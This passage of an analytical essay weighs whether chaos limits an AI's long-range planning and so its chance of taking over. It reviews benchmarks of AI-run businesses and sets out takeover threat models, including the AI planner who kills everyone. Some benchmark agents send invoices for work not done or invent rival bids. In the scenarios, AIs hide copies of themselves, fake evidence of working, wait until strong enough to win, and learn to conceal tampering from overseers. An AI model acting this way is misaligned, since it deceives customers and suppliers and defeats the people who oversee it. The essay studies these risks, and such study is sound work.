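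A society is much less suited to this method, which relies on the system repeatedly returning to nearly the same state so that the controller can learn from earlier passes. Kosoy pointed out that a growing economy doesn't do this. The laboratory systems also have few important variables, and nothing in them notices the controller and changes its behaviour in response. The control of chaos refutes the general claim that unpredictable systems can't be controlled, but it doesn't provide a method for controlling history.

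### A spacecraft sent to a comet

NASA used chaos to steer a spacecraft before the 1990 method existed. ISEE-3, launched in August 1978 to study the solar wind, followed an unstable orbit around a point 1.5 million km from Earth in the direction of the Sun. eoPortal's *ISEE-3 / ICE*, an entry in a catalogue of satellite missions, reports that controllers kept it there for almost four years with 15 small burns, about 82 days apart. The burns changed its speed by an average of 2 metres per second each.

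In 1982, NASA decided to send the ISEE-3 spacecraft to the comet Giacobini–Zinner. Its remaining fuel could change its speed by only about 310 metres per second, roughly 1% of the speed at which Earth orbits the Sun, so engineers also used the Moon's gravity. The spacecraft flew past the Moon five times, and each pass turned a small difference in approach into a large difference in direction. The last flyby, in December 1983, took it within about 120 km of the lunar surface and sent it out of the Earth–Moon system. On 11 September 1985, according to NASA's *ISEE-3/ICE*, it passed 7,862 km from the comet's nucleus, becoming the first spacecraft to visit a comet. Ott considers that the mission depended on chaos in the spacecraft's motion, because without chaos such small burns could not have changed its path so much.

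The engineers planned ahead but did not rely on a fixed plan. The transfer out of the Earth–Moon system took 15 burns, and eoPortal lists only four of these as planned. Three ground stations tracked the spacecraft, and *Trajectory determination support and analysis for ISEE-3 from halo orbit to escape* (1984) gives the accuracy as 0.1 to 10 km in position and 0.3 to 2 centimetres per second in speed. Muhonen, who worked at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, describes several very different sequences of flybys that could also have taken the spacecraft to the comet, though none was as good as the one NASA chose.

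The engineers had advantages that most planners lack. They knew the law of gravity almost perfectly, and they had no opponent. Their success shows that a planner with a good model can achieve a distant goal in a chaotic system using little force, but it shows much less about what a planner could do with a poor model.

### Planning further ahead with a poor model

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns to act by trial and error, have studied what happens when a planner's model is wrong. Their planners usually give less weight to later rewards, counting a reward t steps away at γᵗ of its value, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The planning horizon, roughly how far ahead rewards still carry much weight, is 1/(1 − γ) steps. A γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps, and 0.99 gives 100.

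Jiang and colleagues (2015) studied how far ahead a planner should look when its model is imperfect. They measured planning loss, the reward that the planner misses in the real environment by using its own model and a shortened horizon instead of the true model and the full horizon. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports their finding that intermediate horizons did best, even though the planner's score counted rewards further ahead. The best horizon grew longer as the model became more accurate.

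A planner with a short horizon ignores later consequences, but a longer horizon lets errors in the model accumulate and increases the number of plans that might be best. Both effects make the planner more likely to choose a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. Suppose that many plans are all worth 0, and that the model's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-looking of ten plans will appear to be worth about 1.5 on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.2. The chosen plan is worth 0 in either case, so searching more plans in this example only increases the overestimate.

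This finding supports the chaos argument against a planner that searches more thoroughly than people do but understands the world no better. Such a planner might do best to look no further ahead than a person would, and an elaborate twenty-year strategy could easily be worse than a simple two-year one. If the planner also has a better model, the finding counts against the argument, because the planner can benefit from looking further ahead. In *POMRL* (2022), both more data and better prior knowledge lengthened the best horizon. So the finding isn't evidence that the best horizon for a superhuman planner is close to the human one. How close they are depends on how much anyone could improve on human models of society, which is also the uncertainty in premise 3.

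A planner can use different horizons for different situations. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Xiao, Wu and colleagues trained software to estimate how wrong its model was in each situation, and to plan far ahead only where the model was reliable. It learned more efficiently than the methods they compared it with. A human planner who followed Kosoy's suggestion to plan the slow processes first would do something similar.

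A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can still take the distant future into account. Chess players calculate a few moves and then judge whether the resulting position is good. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a planner of this kind, which adds an estimate of long-term value to the rewards it predicts for the next few steps. In one simulated task, the planner did much better looking five steps ahead than one, but looking nine steps ahead eventually did no better than five. The estimate of long-term value is still a prediction, but a rough one that rates a position without specifying what will follow from it.

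A planner that ignores the distant future may never learn enough to plan for it, because too short a horizon makes gathering information look pointless. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values information with one that plans only for reward, on tasks that require several observations before acting. With γ at 0.9, the two behaved identically, since neither looked far enough ahead for the observations to be worth making. With γ at 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points on a diagnosis task and 22 on a gambling task.

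Some evidence suggests that better prediction can accompany worse planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a model on a simulated navigation task called TwoRoom. At a long horizon, the version that best predicted the next step was the worst at reaching the goal. This may be because the more accurate model led the planner to choose extreme actions. But the versions also differed in how much past information they used, and with only three of them, it is unclear which difference mattered. The result is a reason not to treat a forecasting score as a measure of planning ability, though it is too little evidence to show that accuracy harms planning.

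### Plans that need only rough forecasts

Some plans work in so many possible futures that the planner hardly needs to know which one will happen. Keeping options open is the simplest example. Suppose a company will build a factory in one of two countries. Only one country will turn out to have a large market, and each is equally likely to be the one. A factory there earns 100, and a factory in the other country earns nothing.

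| What the company does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Builds now and guesses the country | 50 |
| Pays 10 to reserve land in both and builds once the answer is clear | 90 |
| Builds now with perfect foresight | 100 |

Perfect foresight is worth 50 to a company that has to commit now but only 10 to one that can wait, because being able to wait provides most of the benefit that foresight would.

Gathering resources that are useful in most futures also reduces the need for long-range prediction. Someone who doesn't know what the economy will look like in 20 years can still be fairly sure that savings, education and reliable friends will help. This plan needs only a vague forecast, which chaos hardly affects. But resources used for preparation are not available for anything else, and other people want them too.

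A planner can also aim for an outcome that many paths lead to, as NASA did with the comet. If a goal has five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The planner doesn't have to know in advance which one it will be. Routes that all require the same minister's support are not independent, because they would all fail if the minister resigned.

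A plan can be reliable without being predictable in detail, as chess shows. Anyone can predict that a modern chess engine will beat the world champion, but predicting all of its moves would require playing as well as it does. Even the engine does not calculate the whole game in advance. It chooses a move and calculates again after the reply. But people can be confident of the result because they know the engine is much stronger than the champion, and the dispute is over whether an AI would be that much stronger than people at long-range planning.

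Flexible plans weaken premise 4 of the chaos argument but lend some support to its conclusion. Human planners, like superhuman ones, can keep options open and save money. If these simple methods achieve most of the possible gain, a superhuman planner can add less. In the factory example, a company with ordinary foresight that is willing to wait ends up only 10 behind a company with perfect foresight. A superhuman planner would have to gain its advantage in other ways, perhaps by finding options that nobody else had noticed or by making options cheaper to hold.

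### Losing contact and meeting resistance

In the online discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, one reader suggested that chaotic systems could equally be called steerable, because someone who knows their state and dynamics can direct them with very little force. Another reader agreed, but added that a chaotic system stops doing what the controller wants once the controller loses contact with it.

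Suppose the planner in the daily-doubling example can shift the quantity by at most 0.03 a day. It can recover after missing one correction, but after missing two in a row it may face an error of 0.08. The largest possible correction leaves 0.05, which grows to 0.10 by the next day, and the planner can never bring the system back. A weak controller therefore needs almost uninterrupted access to the system, and only one with a lot of force in reserve can recover from a longer gap.

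The later flight of ISEE-3 depended on both long-range prediction and the ability to make corrections. In 1986, controllers put the spacecraft on a path around the Sun that would bring it back to the Moon on 10 August 2014, and it arrived on that day. Its motion away from the Earth and Moon was regular enough to plan 28 years ahead, but capturing it into a new orbit required a correction during the approach. NASA had stopped operating the spacecraft in 1997 and later disposed of the equipment needed to communicate with it. A group of enthusiasts regained contact in 2014 and tried to change its velocity by 7 metres per second. They achieved about 0.15 metres per second before the thrust faded, probably because the nitrogen that pushed fuel to the thrusters was gone, and the spacecraft continued around the Sun.

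The reader who raised the problem of lost contact also pointed out that an opponent who observes and corrects more quickly can cancel a small push. The opponent needs much less intelligence than the person who planned the push, and does not need to know who is pushing or why. If a manipulator shifts the quantity in the example by 0.01 and nobody is watching, the effect could exceed 10 after ten days. If an opponent measures the quantity to within 0.01 every day and moves it back, the effect never passes 0.02. Even if the manipulator pushes again every day, the error stays within 0.04, as long as the opponent can make corrections of up to 0.05.

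The tiny pushes that make chaos useful to a controller are also the easiest to cancel, which is a serious objection to stories in which one subtle intervention changes history. However, the objection applies only where somebody is watching the right quantity and has the power to correct it. Central banks check inflation every month, but nobody monitors most friendships, small companies or local committees this way. A manipulator could also disable the person making the corrections first. Opponents can make themselves harder to manipulate by making some decisions at random, since no one can predict the result of a fair coin toss.

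### Which skills gain value

If there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can predict, noticing change early becomes more valuable. When an outbreak of disease doubles every three days, a health agency that detects it nine days sooner faces an eighth as many cases, even if it didn't predict where the outbreak would start. Reacting quickly can also make up for a lack of understanding. A reader of Heninger's pinball essay gave the example of fusion reactors, which contain a turbulent plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. The control systems hold it in place by reacting very fast, though they are not especially sophisticated.

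A controller also has to know what its own actions will do in the near future. Forecasting tournaments hardly test this causal knowledge, so an AI that had reached the limit of ordinary forecasting could still have a lot to learn about controlling a system, and so could people.

Knowing when a model is unreliable also becomes more valuable, because a planner can then judge when to stop looking ahead and start collecting information. So does anything that preserves the ability to act later, such as money, trust or a secure position. Long-range forecasting keeps its full value for irreversible decisions, such as where to bury nuclear waste. A planner that can't see far enough ahead to make such a decision well can only leave a wide margin for error or postpone it.

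## A superhuman strategist against humans with AI tools

How much a planner gains from skill depends on its opponents' skill and resources. An AI that tried to take over would face people with powerful AI tools, so Barak and Edelman compare it with those people rather than with today's unaided humans. They distinguish AI systems that pursue long-term goals from systems that only do short-term tasks, such as writing a program or finding a security flaw. In their view, a takeover is possible only if long-term systems are so much more powerful in several key domains that people using short-term ones cannot compete.

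### An AI chief executive or an AI adviser

The thought experiment is a contest between two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. The advisers can simulate the effects of a decision and recommend what to do, but they have to explain how each recommendation would improve something people can measure. For instance, they might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human decides and later checks the result.

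An AI runs the other firm entirely. Barak and Edelman think it could gain a large advantage only through strategies that show no measurable progress along the way and have no short explanation. They compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has worked out an answer to every possible reply. The owners would have to follow such a strategy blindly to the end, because abandoning it halfway would lose the benefit. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that this would work in the real world, where unforeseen events upset long chains of moves and counter-moves. They therefore expect an AI chief executive to have a modest advantage at most, even though an AI engineer may well dominate a human engineer who lacks AI tools.

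This is a good argument against elaborate strategies, but an AI executive could also use ordinary ones. It could make the same kinds of decisions as a human, faster and with more information. Barak and Edelman consider an AI with a superhuman business instinct that it can't explain. They couldn't rule it out but saw no evidence for it in the successes of deep learning up to 2022.

The adviser model also depends on people being able to judge the advice. Barak and Edelman are optimistic about this because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover. A less confident commenter on the LessWrong copy of their essay compared the human executive to a layperson who has to settle an argument between senior Amazon engineers, each of whom cares only about looking good that day. The commenter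 thought that in practice people get good results from experts by building trust over long periods.

Barak answered that an engineer can promise a concrete result, such as a faster website, which a manager can measure without understanding the code. That works when the result appears within days, but much less well for the decisions in dispute, whose results take years to appear.

### The Swedish test scores

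Barak and Edelman's table of Swedish test scores, which they took from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, also gives earnings:

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
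| Mayor | 0.6 | 679 |
| Member of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyer or judge | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economist | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 640 |

The executives and politicians, who make the longest-range decisions, mostly scored lower than the professionals but earned more. Barak and Edelman infer that the leaders are paid for something other than quick thinking.

Like AI Impacts, several commenters objected that an executive needs other qualities besides intelligence. Suppose that success as an executive depends equally on intelligence and three unrelated traits, such as charisma, energy and judgement of character. Someone whose overall ability is three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the top 0.1%, will on average be only 3/√4, or 1.5, standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, because very few people are exceptional in all four traits.

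Firms also choose imperfectly. If a board's ranking of candidates has a correlation of 0.6 with their true overall ability, the average intelligence of its top choices falls to 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9. That is close to the Swedish figure for large firms, even though in this example intelligence matters as much as any other trait and more of it always helps. We would therefore expect these scores whether or not a far more intelligent executive would do far better.

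Barak and Edelman anticipated part of this. They accept that firms might do better with cleverer executives, but doubt that firms would overlook such an opportunity when they pay executives so much. But one commenter thought this high pay, together with the way executives' skills carry over from one company to another, suggested that executives' mental ability has a large effect on how firms perform.

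Another commenter pointed to research on the question. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which uses the same Swedish data, finds that executives' test scores rise with the size of their firms' assets and with their own pay, though the effect is not very large. Other studies find that some executives consistently get better results than others. Neither finding is conclusive, because large firms may simply attract cleverer candidates, and executives who consistently get better results may do so for reasons other than intelligence.

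Edelman conceded that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay. He said good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning is very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty about the essay's thesis. But he added that even if smarter executives do better, short-term AI tools might give a human executive all of that benefit.

### How much an executive can read

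One objection to Edelman's last point is that an AI executive could take in far more information than a human one. A commenter estimated that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, could read perhaps 1,000 pages of company reports in a day if he did nothing else. Those reports would be summaries, from which other people had removed nearly all the detail. An AI executive could take in the company's data directly, including the record of each customer's clicks. The commenter roughly estimated that it would absorb about 30 million times as much information in the same time. It might notice patterns in customers' behaviour that no summary shows, or see that two distant divisions could help each other.

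The obvious reply is that the human executive's AI tools can read the data too. The commenter considered two cases. If the human still makes the important decisions by combining the tools' reports, an executive who could take in 100 or a million times as much information should have some advantage. If the reports already determine the best decision and the human merely approves it, the firm has built a long-term planner out of short-term parts, and the human is superfluous.

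The first half of the dilemma assumes that more data leads to better strategy, which is not always true. Extra data barely improved Martin and colleagues' predictions about Twitter posts. Most of the commenter's examples, such as better-targeted advertising, also produce results quickly, and Barak and Edelman already expect AI to do such work well. Seeing how distant divisions could help each other is a better example, because it requires detailed knowledge of both.

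The second half doesn't depend on how predictable the world is, and it has a precedent in chess. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since the much stronger program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would have nothing to add.

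A third commenter asked how easily a human with an AI adviser becomes an AI with a human attachment. Barak replied that chief executives today usually aren't the cleverest people in their companies, but that this doesn't make them attachments to their cleverest engineers. The analogy depends on executives contributing something that the engineers can't, so it would fail if the AI were also better at the executive's part of the work.

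### What limits a leader

Barak thinks processing information is not what limits a leader. He can imagine an AI ten times better than he is at proving theorems, but he is not at all sure that one could be ten times better than Joe Biden at being president. He also argues that leaders succeed partly because they suit their circumstances. Steve Jobs made Apple enormously successful but failed with his other computer company, NeXT, and Abraham Lincoln might not have handled the energy crisis of the 1970s as well as he handled the Civil War.

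Kosoy answered that one could say the same of anybody. A brilliant mathematician may prove one great theorem and make no progress on the next. Circumstances matter, but a large enough gap in talent can still produce very lopsided results. She saw no reason to think that evolution had brought humans near the limit of such talent.

Barak also argues that an AI would start at a disadvantage in winning trust, because people choose leaders largely based on who seems to share their interests. It might have to be twice as good as a human to reach the same position. Kosoy replied that an AI could pose as a human or work through a human front, and that plenty of people would volunteer to be that front if it brought them money and status.

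Some owners have since offered AI systems authority openly. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) describes a plan by the start-up Skyfall AI to buy a company and give an AI real power to double its revenue. BFM.ru's *ИИ-модель, управляющая розничным магазином, уволила работника-человека*, a Russian news report, says that an AI running a shop for Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business, dismissed a human employee. These are experiments by AI companies, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary board would do. Distrust is also a separate obstacle from chaos, because it would hold back an AI however good its plans were. It would weaken if AI-run firms began to make more money.

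### Small advantages that add up

Even a slight superiority in judgement can become decisive if a planner can use it often enough. Imagine a series of choices between two options, on each of which a good human planner would be right half the time. A superior planner is right 54% of the time. If each choice is independent of the others, its chance of being right on most of them is:

| Number of choices | Chance of being right on most of them |
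|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 101 | 79% |
| 1,001 | 99% |

As the number of choices increases, the planner's advantage grows faster than the effect of luck. Over 101 choices, the planner is right on about four more than half of them on average, while luck typically shifts the total by five. Over 1,001 choices, the average surplus is 40, and luck typically shifts the total by only 16. On a single decisive gamble, the planner's odds are only four percentage points better than even.

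Forecasting could provide an advantage of this size. Even at the lowest of Alexander's three ceilings, a forecaster would be right 64% of the time on the market's 50% questions, and would almost always be right on most of 101 independent choices. This is a problem for the chaos argument, because even a little room for improvement on each decision can add up to a large total advantage, unless that room is almost zero or only a few decisions matter.

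But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the 99 choices fall into 11 groups of nine, and all nine choices in a group rest on the same judgement, so they are right or wrong together. The planner's chance of being right on most of the 99 falls to 61%. If every choice rests on one theory of how the economy works, the chance is back to 54%. Large strategic decisions are often linked this way, because a company that chooses the wrong market will go on to choose the wrong factories and staff.

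A series of choices can also end early. If each choice carries a 1% risk of bankruptcy, the planner has only a 36% chance of surviving 101 of them. Opponents also learn, so a firm whose rival keeps succeeding can copy the rival's products or hire its staff, which shrinks the rival's advantage on later choices.

One commenter argued that a planner could instead make a small advantage decisive by betting heavily on it. For instance, an army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy might choose the right day to attack. This can work once, but betting heavily again and again is a poor way to use a four-point advantage. Suppose the planner bets at even odds and is right 54% of the time. If it stakes 8% of its money each time, it will typically have about 25 times as much after 1,000 bets. If it stakes half each time, it will typically have lost more than 99.99% of its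 money after 100 bets.

An opponent may also look for the planner's blind spots instead of matching its general skill. Barak pointed to research in which simple strategies, found by searching for weaknesses, beat professional-strength Go programs, though another commenter doubted what one of the studies showed. Humans with AI tools could search for such weaknesses in an AI strategist if they could observe or copy it closely enough to practise against it.

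### AI agents in charge of businesses

When Barak and Edelman wrote, nobody could test how well AI ran a business. Researchers have since put AI agents in charge of many simulated firms and a few real ones, and the agents have often done badly. Barak and Edelman's chaos argument predicts that AI will do about as well as skilled humans because neither can foresee enough. If agents do worse than humans or simple rules in the same market, unpredictability can't be the main reason, so the result doesn't support their argument.

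*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave agents a fictional software company with $1 million and no customers to run for 500 simulated days. The agents set prices, bought advertising, paid for research and negotiated with large customers. They had to infer customer satisfaction and competitors' plans from sales records and social media. Many went bankrupt. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more money than they started with, though not in every run.

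Every model also earned less than a program that followed fixed rules. The program faced the same noisy market, so better results were possible without better foresight. It may have benefited from its designers' knowledge of the simulator, but the models also made obvious mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, built up a large customer base, became more passive once it had plenty of cash, and later lost every customer.

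Other comparisons gave similar results. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), agents ran a simulated cross-border shop, and the best did much worse than strategies designed by people. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated company's finances, and the company survived to the end in only 16% of their attempts. Two finance professionals with the same information and options kept it alive every time and scored $152.2 million, nearly double the best model's $78.8 million. Two people are a tiny sample, and stronger models have appeared since, but the result shows that a skilled planner could cope with the uncertainty.

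*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) removes luck, because the same sequence of actions always produces the same result. The best of 18 models still finished with 1,264 times as much money as the worst, and ten of the 90 runs ended in insolvency. This doesn't quite rule out chaos, because a system can be chaotic without any randomness. But chaos would tend to scramble the rankings, and each new model in Alibaba's Qwen family earned more than the one before.

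Forgetting was one common cause of failure. In *YC-Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated start-up for a year but can see only their last 20 turns, so they have to keep notes. Agents that don't write down which clients have cheated them repeat the same costly mistake.

*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes similar trouble at a real café in Stockholm. Andon Labs gave an agent based on Google's Gemini model a budget of $21,000, and human baristas served the customers. The agent obtained permits and advertised for staff competently, but within about a month of opening it had spent more than $16,000 and taken in $5,700. Some of the money went on setup, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the café to serve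 sandwiches. Andon Labs thinks the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into its working memory, in which case a stock list would have helped it more than a better forecast.

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a test in which seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. One sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, another sent unwanted emails to people it had found on a jobs forum, and almost all spent most of the time paused. In an earlier test, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave a model a working iPhone app to promote for 24 hours. The model improved the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, and gained five users and no revenue. That fits Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI would be better at engineering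 than at running a company, though a day is far too short to test long-range planning.

The most recent test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, is harder to interpret. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. They couldn't contact strangers to sell to them, and had to deliver every product within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money:

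| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Unpredictability may have mattered more here, because nobody can be sure which new product will sell, and a human founder might well lose money in the first three days too. Astra came first by spending little. It had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, but Andon Labs attributed this more to pessimism than to data, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). The test included no human founders for comparison, so it can't show whether the pessimism was justified.

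Agents are improving quickly at running simpler businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with suppliers that overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, compared with $7,524 for the older GPT-5.5, and the best score has risen by about $822 a month. The strongest models work steadily all year and find good prices. Some of the gains come from dishonesty. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set an earlier record while inventing rival bids to put pressure on suppliers, breaking truces with competitors and ignoring refunds.

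Ordinary incompetence therefore explains most of the failures whose causes researchers could identify. In their essay, Barak and Edelman give a reason other than chaos why AI might learn management more slowly than programming. If an AI in training learns only from the final result, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, it will rarely reach a success to learn from. If that chance is 1% per step, only about 0.7% of attempts would get through 500 steps. Better training methods might solve this problem, and it doesn't limit how well anyone could plan.

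None of these tests pits an AI-run firm against a human executive with AI advisers, but two of them measure skill against rivals. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade in which the model under test runs one roaster and another model runs the five firms it deals with. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has eight AI-run companies compete in one market for 500 simulated days. To measure an agent's contribution, it reruns the same company under a standard set of rules, with the same rivals and economic conditions. Putting a human with AI advisers in charge of that company would test Barak and Edelman's prediction directly.

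## The first conclusion: catastrophe without a superhuman planner

If the chaos argument is right, an AI gains little from planning better than a skilled human. An AI that plans only as well as a skilled human would then be almost as likely to take over as a superhuman planner. The argument doesn't show whether both chances are high or negligible.

Accepting the argument should lower some people's estimates of the risk, and it gives nobody a reason to raise theirs. Someone might put the chance of a takeover at 20% if AI plans far better than people do and at 5% if it plans about as well. If the argument convinces them that no AI can plan much better, they should settle near 5%. Someone with estimates of 20% and 18% would hardly change their mind. The two disagree about whether an AI's other advantages, such as numbers, speed, technical skill and positions of trust, would be enough for a takeover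 without superior planning.

If that premise is true, a catastrophe can happen without a superhuman planner, whether or not the world is chaotic. If it is false and the chaos argument is sound, even a superhuman planner would be unlikely to succeed. So anyone arguing that an AI with ordinary foresight is dangerous needs an argument that doesn't depend on chaos.

### Short plans and large numbers

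One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay tried to answer as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI takeover, might have. The commenter argued that an AI with no advantage in long-range planning would make simple, short plans that used the advantages it had, rather than elaborate long-range ones. In the commenter's example, the AI hacks into computer networks and spreads hidden copies of itself, so nobody can switch it off. It then designs nanotechnology, finds people who are skilled and gullible enough to build it, and kills everyone once it can survive without human infrastructure.

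Chaos is little obstacle to this plan, because each step relies mainly on engineering rather than on a forecast of world events. But the plan requires superhuman engineering instead of superhuman planning to make each step work, and nobody has shown that the later steps are possible.

Another commenter suggested that an AI might have no particular takeover plan. Knowing that the future is hard to predict, it would gather money and influence, which are useful for almost any goal and so need not alarm anyone. Once it had enough, it might be able to overpower humanity even if it was worse than humans at long-range planning. One of the essay's two authors asked why an AI would be more likely to manage this than an ambitious human with short-term AI tools. The commenter agreed that such a human might manage it too. The author replied that deterrence and coordination might then stop both, provided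 the AI was not much more capable than its human opponents.

Numbers and speed could provide that extra capability. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and critic of Heninger and Johnson, imagined an AI doing the work of 10 trillion smart people, each at 100 times human speed. In a year, such an AI would do as much thinking as 10¹⁵ people, or about 125,000 times the number of people alive today. It could not forecast beyond the prediction horizon, but its speed would help it with feedback control, because it could work out a correction in minutes where a human team needed days. Byrnes used the example to show how far AI could surpass humans, not to predict what anyone will build soon.

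*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky 2022) makes a more modest assumption, that AI can do roughly any job a person can do remotely but has no superhuman abilities. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. If training takes 300 million times as much computing as running one copy for a year, the developer can use the same machines to run 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates that there would be several hundred million copies, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assuming that the first such system appears around 2036. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

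Karnofsky expects the AIs to find somewhere safe to run before people try the obvious defence of switching the computers off. They might pay or threaten people to rent servers for them, or stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing their jobs. Until they were strong enough to win, they would mostly behave well, much as people preparing a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. This would require patience and some ordinary planning, but the AIs would not have to predict years ahead when their opportunity would come.

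Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to defeat humanity and cooperate with each other, and he leaves the reasons to other essays. He argues that having many rival AI companies would not protect people, because only the total strength of AIs and humans would matter, but this holds only if the rivals' AIs take the same side. If they don't, many of the hundreds of millions of copies would be working for the defenders.

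Large numbers also add more labour than foresight, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, argues that a takeover is plausible but probably doesn't depend on so many copies. In a later interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky raises the concern that a "population explosion" of human-level AIs could outpace human decision-making, which is a point about speed as well as numbers.

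### Hypothesis 2

Barak and Edelman think that numbers and technical skill would not be enough for AIs to take control, because people would have them too. They divide the case for a loss of control into two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 is that there will be a powerful AI with long-term goals, which they accept for the sake of argument. Hypothesis 2 is that in several key domains, *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They argue that loss of control requires both, since a hostile AI would have to defeat future humans, who will have their own AI systems with short-term goals. If those systems are as good as the hostile AI at technical work, its only remaining advantage is long-range planning, and the chaos argument implies that this advantage is small.

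Hypothesis 2 is about goals rather than planning skill. Barak and Edelman define an AI as having a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation, in hindsight, of what the AI did. They expect developers to train most powerful systems on short tasks and see no reason for such training to produce a long-term goal unless the goal helps with those tasks.

Barak and Edelman illustrate this with GPT-3, a language model that learned to predict the next word in text written by people. A model that maximized its total score over a long passage of its own could do so by repeating the word "blah". The first few repetitions would score badly, but after about ten, each further "blah" would be almost certain and would score well. GPT-3 does not do this, because its training scored each prediction separately. Barak and Edelman expect that an AI programmer trained one task at a time would similarly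 have no reason to accept a low score on today's task to make tomorrow's easier.

Their argument that Hypothesis 2 is necessary assumes that equally good tools on both sides roughly cancel out, which may be false if attacking is easier than defending. People might also choose long-term systems without needing them. Another commenter suggested that almost everyone might adopt such systems even if they were only slightly better, with an advantage equivalent to 50% more computing power. Short-term AI could then be nearly as powerful but do little to protect anyone, because hardly anybody would use it.

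### How training could produce a long-term goal

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied to Barak and Edelman. He sympathised with their doubts about an AI that outwits humanity through elaborate strategy. But he thought they had considered only one way for Hypothesis 2 to come true, in which people train AI on long-term goals because they want its long-range plans. He described two others, neither of which requires the AI to plan further ahead than a human can.

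One arises when people discover an AI's tampering late and penalise it. Christiano's example is a company that uses an AI to write code:

1. The company could judge the code by reading it. But running the code and seeing what users report in the first hour is often a better test, so the company rewards the AI for good results.
2. This also rewards code that only appears to work, for instance because it alters the logs or deletes complaints.
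3. Much later, the company talks to some users directly and discovers the deception. It adds the case to the training data as an example of what not to do.
4. The AI may learn not to tamper. Or it may learn not to tamper *in any way that the company would later discover*. It then cares about events long after the task, although the company only wanted an hour of good results.
5. The company keeps finding and penalising tampering over longer periods. Eventually the only failures left are those it cannot correct, perhaps because AI systems have already taken control.

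Christiano regards this as a kind of overfitting, in which training produces a system that passes the checks but doesn't do what they were meant to ensure. It could happen even if nobody trained on the discovered cases. Suppose 5% of AI systems have long-term goals, and the other 95% take every short-term chance to tamper. If each round of checks removes 90% of the second group and none of the first, the share of systems with long-term goals rises from 5% to 34% after one round and 84% after two.

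Edelman objected that this would end in disaster only if businesses ignored the danger. He argued that an AI would need to hide its tampering almost perfectly, because the first serious failures to come to light would alarm people. He compared a misaligned AI to a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting, which can cost a firm so much that it takes expensive precautions. Another commenter thought antibiotic overuse was a better comparison, since each user gets a quick benefit while the harm builds up elsewhere.

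Christiano did not expect AI to be good at tampering until training made it so. He worried that a company can quickly train away any problem common enough to hurt its profits, and that this may only teach the AI to hide the problem better. He thought companies would probably adopt a proper solution if it was fairly easy, but that many would carry on without one if it was hard, arguing that their competitors would do the same.

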